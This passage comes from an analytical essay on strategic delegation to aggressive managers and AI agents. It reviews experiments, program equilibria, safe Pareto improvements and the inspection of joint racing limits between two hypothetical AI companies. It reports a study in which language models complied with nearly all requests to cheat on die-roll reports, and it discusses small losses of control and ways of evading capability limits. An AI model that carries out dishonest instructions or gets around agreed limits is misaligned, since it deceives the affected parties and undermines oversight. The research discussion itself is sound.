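| Only the rival offers it | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Both offer it | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, offering the bonus makes the owner money whatever the rival does, but in all three versions of the experiment it lost the owner money, regardless of the rival's choice. Given how the managers behaved, owners who refused to offer it were right.

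The problem was that the managers without a bonus did not back off. The aggressive managers produced an average of between 23.9 and 26.3 units, so under the experiment's formula their rivals' best reply was about 17 or 18 units, well below what those rivals made. The rivals gave up some of their own pay to keep the other firm from getting ahead, and Huck and colleagues suggest they did so because people dislike ending up behind someone else.

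Owners may also have been cooperating by not offering the bonus, as people often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation in such experiments usually declines with practice, whereas here the bonus became rarer over time in the two versions with four output choices a year. In one of them, nobody offered it in the last five years.

The result might not carry over to Ash and Birch. The firms in the experiment were identical, so a lead for one of them may have looked unfair. Huck and colleagues think delegation might work better between firms with different costs. Owners in the experiment could also offer only one size of bonus. And an AI agent working for Birch might not resent Ash's agent. Learning software like the kind Kolumbus and Nisan describe would cut back because that is more profitable.

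### Owners who could set the degree of aggression

*Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues, 2016) reports almost the opposite result. In the experiment, 144 students in Spain played 50 rounds as owners and managers. Each owner could reward the manager for a mix of profit and revenue, or for a mix of profit and the difference between the firm's profit and its rival's, and then set the weights. Only 4% to 6% of contracts rewarded profit alone. Owners chose the relative-profit contract 72% of the time overall, and its share rose from under 40% in the first round to nearly 90% in the last.

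Much of the difference may come from the options owners were given. In Berlin, the ordinary contract was one of two options. In Spain, an owner who wanted an ordinary manager had to put all the weight on profit, and any lower weight made the manager more aggressive. No owner could choose a manager less aggressive than the owner.

Owners may also have split the difference between the two goals they were offered instead of calculating the best weights. When both owners use contracts on relative profit, the weight on the firm's own profit should in theory be 0.67, but owners chose 0.47 to 0.49 on average. When both use contracts on revenue, it should be 0.2, but owners chose 0.58 to 0.61. These averages hardly changed with the rival's type of contract.

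When a manager's own contract changed, output moved only about a sixth as much as theory predicts. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no significant response to the rival's contract, and an aggressive delegate has strategic value only if the rival's manager responds to its contract. When both owners used contracts based on relative profit, each earned roughly 20,000 a round in the experiment's currency. Theory predicts 60,000 with the equilibrium contracts and 71,000 with managers who maximize profit.

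Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, let principals choose a delegate either softer or more aggressive than themselves. They ran the experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University, using neutral words such as "weight" and "input" to avoid suggesting a business rivalry. About half played a game of strategic substitutes and the rest a game of strategic complements. Principals made their delegates aggressive in 73.6% of cases with substitutes and in almost 60% with complements, even though theory recommends a soft delegate in that game.

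The next table puts these choices on one scale. Each delegate tries to maximize its own principal's payoff minus some percentage of the rival principal's payoff, so a higher percentage means a more aggressive delegate.

| | Theory recommends | Principals chose, on average | Equilibrium given how delegates really behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, relative-profit contracts | 33% | 51% to 53% | Not estimated |
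| Potters and Yang, substitutes | 29% | 28% | 14% |
| Potters and Yang, complements | Adding 67% instead | 16% | 9% |

The match between 29% and 28% supports the theory, but it didn't help the principals much. In theory, the rival's delegate should cut its input by about 0.29 for each unit that an aggressive delegate adds. Potters and Yang estimate that it cut its input by only about 0.08. A principal who alone switched from a neutral delegate to the recommended one would therefore have gained about 0.1%, instead of the predicted 3%. Principals in this game earned 64.5 on average, 12% less than the 73.5 predicted when everyone has a neutral delegate.

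With complements, delegates cooperated more than their instructions called for. Potters and Yang think this is why principals did not make them soft. If delegates are already too generous, it makes sense to push them slightly toward aggression, but principals pushed harder than that reasoning supports.

People do choose aggressive delegates without advice, at least when they can directly set how aggressive the delegate is. It's less clear that they do this to make the rival back off, because most of them did it even in the game where it should have made the rival more aggressive. The evidence is also more limited than the number of participants suggests, because people who play against one another influence one another. Potters and Yang had only five independent sessions for each game, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues had six independent groups for each of their two versions.

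### Sending someone else to bargain

In bargaining, a delegate can help by making the principal harder to punish. Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy tested delegation in 2001 with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and neither person gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. According to Huck and colleagues, proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. Responders may have been less willing to reject a low offer because doing so would also have hurt the delegate.

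An AI agent wouldn't give Ash this protection because it has no fee to lose. If Birch walked away from the negotiation, it would hurt only Ash and Birch.

People may also delegate to avoid blame. Potters and Yang mention one experiment in which people escaped punishment for unfair offers by having a delegate make them, and another in which people used delegates for unfair decisions without feeling morally responsible. Neither motive depends on the rival backing off. If the head of Ash is eager to appoint the aggressive agent, the counselor might ask whether the head would make the same decisions in person. A head who wants to avoid personally cutting the safety tests has a reason to delegate that doesn't improve Ash's payoff.

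Using delegates may also make agreement less likely. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, observe that people who bargain face to face in a laboratory are extremely good at reaching efficient deals, yet bargaining often seems to break down in the real world. They attribute the difference to the fact that real bargaining usually takes place between the principals' agents. If they are right, the data-center example understates the risk, because it assumed that talks fail only when two tough instructions clash. Delegates might also miss deals that neither side had told them to refuse.

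### What people tell AI agents to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that how people give instructions can matter more than whether they delegate. They paid 597 people according to the reported results of ten private die rolls, which participants could misreport. Some participants reported the results themselves, while others had a machine do it.

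| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A repeat of the experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at about the same rates as before. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions are tempting because people can get the machine to cheat without telling it how.

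The participants in this experiment had no rivals, so it doesn't test strategic delegation, and misreporting a die roll for a few cents is not the same as competing hard. But the head of Ash would have a similar dial, and it is easier to set an agent to "maximize market share" than to write "release the model with half of its safety tests unfinished". A counselor should therefore list the specific actions the agent would probably take at the proposed setting and ask the head to approve them.

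The machines also complied more often than people did. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human helpers. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Human helpers were much more likely to refuse, even though complying would have earned them money. Köbis and colleagues reduced the machines' compliance by adding explicit prohibitions, but usually couldn't eliminate it. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, a principal who replaces a human manager with an AI agent may lose an unwritten check, because the manager might have refused.

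People don't always use AI agents selfishly. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played a game in groups of four. Each started with 40 coins and could pay some into a shared account over ten rounds. If the group paid in at least 80, its members kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 50% chance of losing it. Paying in a fair share of 20 when the group reached its target therefore had the same expected value as paying in nothing when the group missed it.

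Some groups made their own payments, while others programmed agents that nobody could adjust during the game. When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups with agents paid in significantly more. They overshot in the first game, averaging 91.8 coins. After seeing the result, they could reprogram the agents for a second game, and the average fell to 79.9. Despite paying more, the groups with agents didn't reach the target more often than the other groups.

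When players could also pay 1 or 3 coins, groups with agents paid in no more than groups that played for themselves, and they failed more often. The groups that played for themselves succeeded 91% of the time. Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors in the agents' programs, which a person could have made up for by paying an extra coin in the last round.

This is a small-scale loss of control. The agents' goals were fine, but their principals still lost money because they couldn't step in. The result also makes it harder to predict how people will instruct AI agents in a race, since the same person might program an agent to be generous when working toward a shared target and harsh when competing against a rival. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more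 or less cooperative.

### AI agents that negotiate

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) directly set how aggressive AI negotiators were. They ran 1,737 price negotiations between language models, most of which were instructed to adopt a personality. The seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay at most 60.

| Personality | Average price as seller | Draws as seller | Average price as buyer | Draws as buyer |
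|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 4% | 46.38 | 4% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 5% | 47.04 | 2% |
| None | 47.54 | 9% | 50.99 | 8% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 3% | 52.39 | 9% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 8% | 52.33 | 9% |

The competitive seller got about 8 more than the seller with no personality, which roughly doubled its margin over cost. It's unclear how many deals it lost, because Jeon and colleagues count both failed negotiations and sales at exactly 50 as draws. But it had few draws, and even if all of them were failed deals, it would still have earned about twice as much as the seller with no personality.

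These results strongly support using an aggressive AI negotiator only against a fixed rival. The experiment had seven personalities, so a competitive agent usually faced a milder one, and the averages don't show what happened when two competitive agents met. The models may also have conceded too easily. Sales above 50 averaged 59.5 and sales below 50 averaged 41.4, so the losing side typically gave up nearly everything it could. The experiment used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model working for Birch would probably not concede so easily.

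People seem reluctant to hand over a negotiation completely. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Players valued the colors differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, but they didn't know each other's values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the move a player had planned, and a delegate moved without waiting for approval. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

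When participants were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach, and 21% none of them. Yet groups did best when they had access to the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the delegate was associated with a further 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's improvement was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help.

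They think the adviser did little to help the groups because people changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades. In the games with an adviser, only about half of the completed trades started from an AI suggestion. The time limit may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds to propose a trade and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond.

The delegate in this experiment was not aggressive. Its offers improved the trades available to everyone, and players who didn't use it gained 21.6% more. A counselor loyal to one player wouldn't count other players' gains as a benefit, and might worry about them. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, found a similar pattern in simulations of households that let AI agents schedule their appliances. Households that adopted cooperative agents weren't structurally worse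 off, but in some conditions non-adopters gained more.

Separate loyalties can cause trouble even when AI agents aren't aggressive, as in Paliskara and colleagues' test, where the agents were often idle. If Ash and Birch do badly after both appoint agents, their counselors shouldn't assume aggression was the cause.

### Would explaining the theory make people more aggressive?

None of these experiments compared principals who received an explanation of strategic delegation with principals who didn't, so they don't test whether a counselor's explanation would change the delegates people choose.

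The closest evidence is an experiment by Du, Heywood and Ye (2013), which Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues describe. One owner wanted profit and the other wanted to maximize social welfare. The results matched the theory only partly, and only when owners had first practiced with robot managers. Owners may therefore need to learn how a delegate responds before they can use one strategically. But practice is different from advice, and it could teach owners that an aggressive delegate doesn't help them.

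Following the theory more closely would not always mean choosing a more aggressive delegate, either. Owners in the Berlin experiment would have offered the bonus more often. In Spain, owners would have chosen milder contracts on relative profit and harsher ones on revenue. In Potters and Yang's experiment, almost nothing would have changed in the game with substitutes, but aggressive delegates would have become soft ones in the game with complements.

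A loyal counselor should also report what happened when people handed control to a more aggressive agent. In Berlin, when only one owner offered its manager the bonus, that owner earned between 4% and 30% less than if neither had offered it. A counselor with those figures would have advised against the bonus. In Potters and Yang's game with substitutes, a counselor would have suggested a delegate about half as aggressive as the ones people chose on their own. In both cases, a principal who was told about the evidence would probably be less aggressive than one who was taught only the theory.

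People might also hear the explanation and still do what they had planned. Many players in Zhu and colleagues' study overrode an adviser that suggested better trades than their own. A head of Ash who likes the aggressive agent might remember the promised gain and forget the conditions.

Researchers could test this cheaply by adding two groups to Potters and Yang's experiment. One would hear how much a principal gains by being the only one with an aggressive delegate. The other would also hear what happens when both principals have one and how weakly real rivals respond. If the group that heard only about the lone gain chose the most aggressive delegates, the danger would come from giving only half of the explanation. If both groups chose more aggressive delegates than people who heard no explanation, even a complete and truthful explanation could make a race worse.

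## Recommending conditional delegation or a joint limit

So far the counselor could recommend an aggressive delegate for Ash or none, much like the owners in Berlin, who could offer a sales bonus or not. But Ash could also appoint a delegate that holds back as long as Birch's does, or agree with Birch to limit how aggressive their delegates may be. If both companies would otherwise race and get 18 each, in the units used earlier, either option could leave Ash better off.

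### Pay that stops rising at a target

In the output market, the two owners together would earn the most if each firm made 1/8. The price would be 3/4, and each owner would earn 1/32, or 28.1 in the same units. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that owners can reach this outcome through their choice of contracts if everyone knows what those contracts are. More generally, any outcome in which neither owner could gain without the other losing can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game.

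*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes a contract under which a manager's pay rises with the owner's profit, but only up to the profit the owner would get from full cooperation, which is 1/32 here. When firm 2 produces 1/8, firm 1 could raise its profit to about 0.035 by producing 3/16, but its manager would earn nothing extra.

Owner 2 can't gain by switching to an aggressive manager. Together, the two firms can earn at most 1/16, so if firm 1 still reaches its target, at most 1/32 is left for owner 2. If firm 2 produces so much that firm 1 can't reach its target, firm 1's manager goes back to maximizing profit. Owner 2 can then get at most the Stackelberg leader's profit, which is also 1/32.

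But flat pay leaves firm 1's manager free to choose any output from 1/8 to 1/4 when firm 2 produces 1/8, because every output in that range meets firm 1's target. A manager who enjoys running a larger firm might choose 1/4, which would halve owner 2's profit. An AI agent with even a slight preference for growth could do the same. Merzoni argues that the result would not hold if owners also had to use pay to motivate managers whose effort they can't observe.

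### Why simpler contracts lead to a loss

Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, show that contracts based on profit and revenue allow only one outcome, because the manager always cuts output by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. That rewards the rival for expanding. Pay that also depends on the rival's profit, as in Miller and Pazgal's contracts, can change this response.

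Suppose each manager adds s units when the rival adds one. An owner who adds one unit therefore lowers the price by 1 + s, and neither owner wants to change its output when each firm produces 1/(6 + 2s).

| When the rival adds one unit, the manager | s | Each firm makes | Each owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts half a unit | −1/2 | 1/5 | 18 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1/6 | 25 |
| Adds one unit | 1 | 1/8 | 28.1 |

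In the last row, owner 2 knows that firm 1 will match whatever firm 2 makes, so it does best with 1/8. By Polo and Tedeschi's formula, an owner gets a manager like this by counting the firm's own costs double and deducting three times the rival's profit. Anyone reading that contract might take it for the most hostile one in the industry. (If both managers only match each other, nothing fixes the level at which they match, so a workable contract has to be more complicated.)

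These richer contracts make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Polo and Tedeschi prove that any outcome giving each side at least what it could secure for itself can be an equilibrium. Many of those outcomes are bad for both owners, so the owners still have to settle on a good one.

In Merzoni's model, each owner offers pay that is worth the manager's effort only if both firms hold back. If owner 2 then makes its own manager more aggressive, manager 1 threatens to quit, both firms renegotiate, and the owners end up with the usual 18 each. This arrangement would fail if firms could renegotiate secretly, so the model requires everyone to see the final contracts before production starts. In *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, Katz (2006) lets the contracts refer to each other directly and finds that cooperation is then possible even when owners can't see what their managers do.

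### Delegates that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing an action, much as one contract can refer to another. The simplest cooperative program for Ash would hold back if Birch's code is identical to its own and race otherwise.

If both companies submit this program, each gets 25. If Birch submits anything else, Ash's program races and Birch gets at most 18. Birch therefore does best by submitting the same program, even if the companies never meet again. Tennenholtz extends the idea to games with any number of players, where programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to hurt it.

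The comparison is purely textual, so one extra space in Birch's file would start a race. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls such equilibria very brittle and studies programs that run the rival's program instead of comparing text. One such program, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates with some small probability without running the rival's program, and otherwise does whatever the rival's program would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

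If that probability is 5%, two copies always cooperate and get 25 each. A rival that always races gets 18.5 on average (0.05 × 28 + 0.95 × 18), so it would have done better to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

Ash and Birch could rent the same AI model and give it the same prompt, which would come close to submitting identical code. But each would need proof that the other was running that prompt, so they would probably need a host they both trusted.

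### Changing the instructions so that nobody loses

Conditional delegates help only if the principals can agree on how to cooperate, which is hard when they disagree about what would happen without a deal. Suppose Ash and Birch both want a supplier's next batch of chips. Each delegate can insist or yield, and if both insist, the companies go to court. If each company's head expects the other side to yield, neither will accept an even split.

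The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in 2022, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals jointly change their delegates' instructions so that, however the delegates would have played, neither principal is worse off and at least one may be better off. In the original method, the principals restrict the delegates to certain actions and tell them to act as if the payoffs were different. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could have their delegates settle the dispute by lottery, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

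*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that fits the dispute over chips. Besides insisting or yielding, Birch's delegate could drop its claim, leaving Ash with 8 and Birch with 0. It never would, because yielding always gets Birch more. The heads agree that their delegates will first write "insist" or "yield" on paper, and that the companies will then act on the result as follows.

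| What the delegates write | Without the agreement | With the agreement | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | Ash −9, Birch −9 | Ash −2, Birch −2 | Go to court with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield |
| Only Ash insists | Ash 5, Birch 1 | Ash 5, Birch 3 | Birch drops its claim and Ash pays it 3 |
| Only Birch insists | Ash 1, Birch 5 | Ash 3, Birch 5 | Birch drops its claim and Ash pays it 5 |
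| Both yield | Ash 3, Birch 3 | Ash 4, Birch 4 | Birch drops its claim and Ash pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each delegate faces the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choice. The heads can't simply cancel the court case, because the delegates would then insist more often. But neither head loses from the agreement, whatever each expected to happen.

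*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains the two assumptions behind this conclusion. The first is that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and the second is that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second might fail for AI agents built on language models, which may respond to a game's wording as well as its payoffs. Ash and Birch could test this by running their agents on both versions many times.

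The principals may also have firm beliefs about how the delegates will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025, first released in 2024) extends the method to this case. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals, who get 3 and 1 from the first time slot, 1 and 3 from the second, 1 each from the third, and nothing if the assistants disagree. The assistants might each hold out for their own principal's favorite slot, in which case the meeting doesn't happen.

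DiGiovanni and colleagues give each assistant a program that can renegotiate. The program works out what the two default programs would do. If they would fail to agree, and the other program would also switch to the third slot, it switches. Otherwise, it keeps to its default. A principal might worry that being willing to renegotiate weakens its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, it is never worse for a player to be willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. An important assumption is that rivals won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The guarantee is also empty when the lowest efficient payoff is zero, as it would be in the data-center talks if one side could end up with all 100.

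To see how often any of this helps, Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested it on 350,000 random two-player games in which each player had three to nine options.

| What the principals can do | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Change the delegates' goals, as in the original method | 6.4% |
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Let the delegates play on paper first | 9.0% |
| Let the delegates play on paper and make payments | 46.3% |

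In 71% of the cases counted in the last figure, only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing but would have no reason to sign. Real disputes aren't random games, so these percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often Ash and Birch could use one.

An outside investor can help when payments between the two companies can't. Suppose Birch could not drop its claim. Every outcome except court would then be worth 6 in total, so payments would only move money from one company to the other. The companies could instead promise never to go to court, and to pay an investor 24 if both delegates insisted on paper. Each company would then lose as much as it would have in court, but the investor would have paid them for this promise in advance. If each delegate insists a sixth of the time, the promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

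### What inspections of a joint limit must achieve

Ash and Birch have less to disagree about in the race itself. Both counselors can work out that each company gets 18 if both appoint aggressive delegates and 25 under a joint limit, so the limit is worth 7 to each. But it is hard to keep to, because if one company breaks it while the other complies, the first gains 3 and the other loses 9.

If Ash could cheat unnoticed, a counselor loyal only to Ash would have to admit that cheating would benefit Ash. Birch knows this, so Ash needs inspectors who could detect any cheating on Ash's side.

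Suppose the race goes in rounds, and after each round there is a probability p that another follows. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the agreement then collapses for good. A company that cheats once gains 3. If it is caught and the race continues, it loses 7 a round for an average of 1/(1 − p) rounds. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

d ≥ 3(1 − p)/7p.

Inspectors may also accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. If this happens with probability f each round, complying is worth less, and d must be 10f/7 higher.

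| Chance of another round | Detection needed with no false alarms | Detection needed with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% | 100% | Not possible |

Even weak inspections can protect an agreement that both sides expect to last. But as the race nears its end, the threat of the agreement collapsing deters less and less, and even perfect inspections can't make up for that. The companies could instead leave deposits with a third party. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of a false alarm, each deposit would have to exceed 3/(0.5 − 0.1) = 7.5.

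False alarms do more damage than you would expect from the detection figures. When there is a 90% chance of another round, a joint limit that nobody breaks is worth 70 to each company in total. With 10% false alarms, it is worth about 37, because a false alarm soon ends it. A conditional delegate that races as soon as it detects a violation has the same weakness.

If Ash complies and Birch cheats, Ash gets 16, which is 9 less than with a working limit but only 2 less than the 18 Ash would get with no limit. So even in a single round, Ash does better by complying than by having no agreement if the chance that Birch complies is above 2/9, or about 22%. This would not hold if one round's lead could decide the whole race. Inspectors would then have to catch a cheat before it got that far ahead.

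A limit is harder to keep when more firms are involved. With five firms in the output market, breaking the limit alone would raise a firm's profit by 80%, while a collapse would cut it by 73%. If another round is 90% likely, inspectors would need to catch a cheat 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the chance of another round were below about 52%, the threat of collapse would not deter cheating even if inspectors caught every cheat.

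### Paying the rival to hold back

If Birch refuses to sign, Ash could offer it money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a player who can commit both to an action and to payments that depend on what the other player does. Ash could hold back and pay Birch 3 to hold back too, leaving Ash with 22 and Birch with 28. Or Ash could race and pay Birch 2 to hold back, leaving Ash with 26 and Birch with 18.

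On these numbers alone, a loyal counselor would rank the second offer slightly above the joint limit. But Birch could make the same offer first, Ash would still need inspectors to check what it had bought, and paying a competitor to compete less may break the law. I would therefore take the joint limit's 25 over the second offer's less certain 26.

A rival can also use binding offers for extortion. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two players would normally get 10 each. The first player commits to paying the second 2 whenever the second chooses a particular move, unless the second pays the first 3. If the second player refuses, the bonus tempts it into that move, the first player changes its own move in response, and the second ends up with 6. Paying the 3 would leave it with 7, so it pays. If Birch offers Ash money with conditions, the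 counselor should work out what would happen if Ash refused.

### What the counselor can truthfully say

If the earlier checks favored an aggressive delegate, the counselor could tell the head of Ash:

> Try for a limit on both companies first, because it would give you 25, and you should expect 18 if both of you race. Sign if the inspections would make Birch expect to lose by cheating, and then keep to the limit, because you would expect to lose by cheating too. If Birch refuses, or nobody can check, and you expect Birch to race, appoint the aggressive delegate as long as you expect to lose less than a ninth of your payoff through loss of control. You will probably get about 18 before that loss, not 28, but that is still better than the 16 you would get by holding back alone. Appoint the delegate for a fixed term, and tell Birch that you will hold back whenever it accepts a limit you can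 both check.

### Choosing what the limit should measure

A limit that both companies can check must also measure the capability it is meant to restrict. Suppose Ash and Birch agreed to limit their models' capability as measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Birch could stay within the limit and continue the race by making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Even inspectors who measured perplexity perfectly would have no chance of catching Birch, because it would have broken no rule.

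Ash's counselor should therefore ask how Birch could still get ahead while complying fully. A limit on several measures at once, including computing power and task performance, would leave fewer ways around it but might also produce more false alarms.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The contracts that earn each owner 28.1 would also make the two firms a cartel. The owners together would gain 20 and customers would lose 44, compared with when both managers are aggressive. Merzoni opens with Adam Smith's 1776 warning that meetings between people in the same trade end in "a conspiracy against the public".

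Such arrangements can even look generous. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Because the others would match any price cut at once, a seller would win no customers by cutting its price, and every seller does best by charging the monopoly price.

Even if Ash doesn't care about customers' losses, its counselor has to account for fines and lawsuits. The counselor also can't claim that a plan to keep prices high is a safety measure, because that would be a lie.

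A limit on racing may help outsiders if it reduces a danger they share. Holding both companies to undistorted delegates would cut their total speed by a sixth, but users would get new systems later. If the danger to bystanders is small, society as a whole could lose from the limit.

The counselor can make a harmful deal less likely by choosing carefully what it limits. An agreement to finish certain safety tests before release targets the danger directly, while one that fixes prices, divides up customers or caps how much computing each company may sell mostly protects profits. Because an agreement that works only in secret is probably a cartel, Ash should also publish the terms and ask competition authorities about them before signing.
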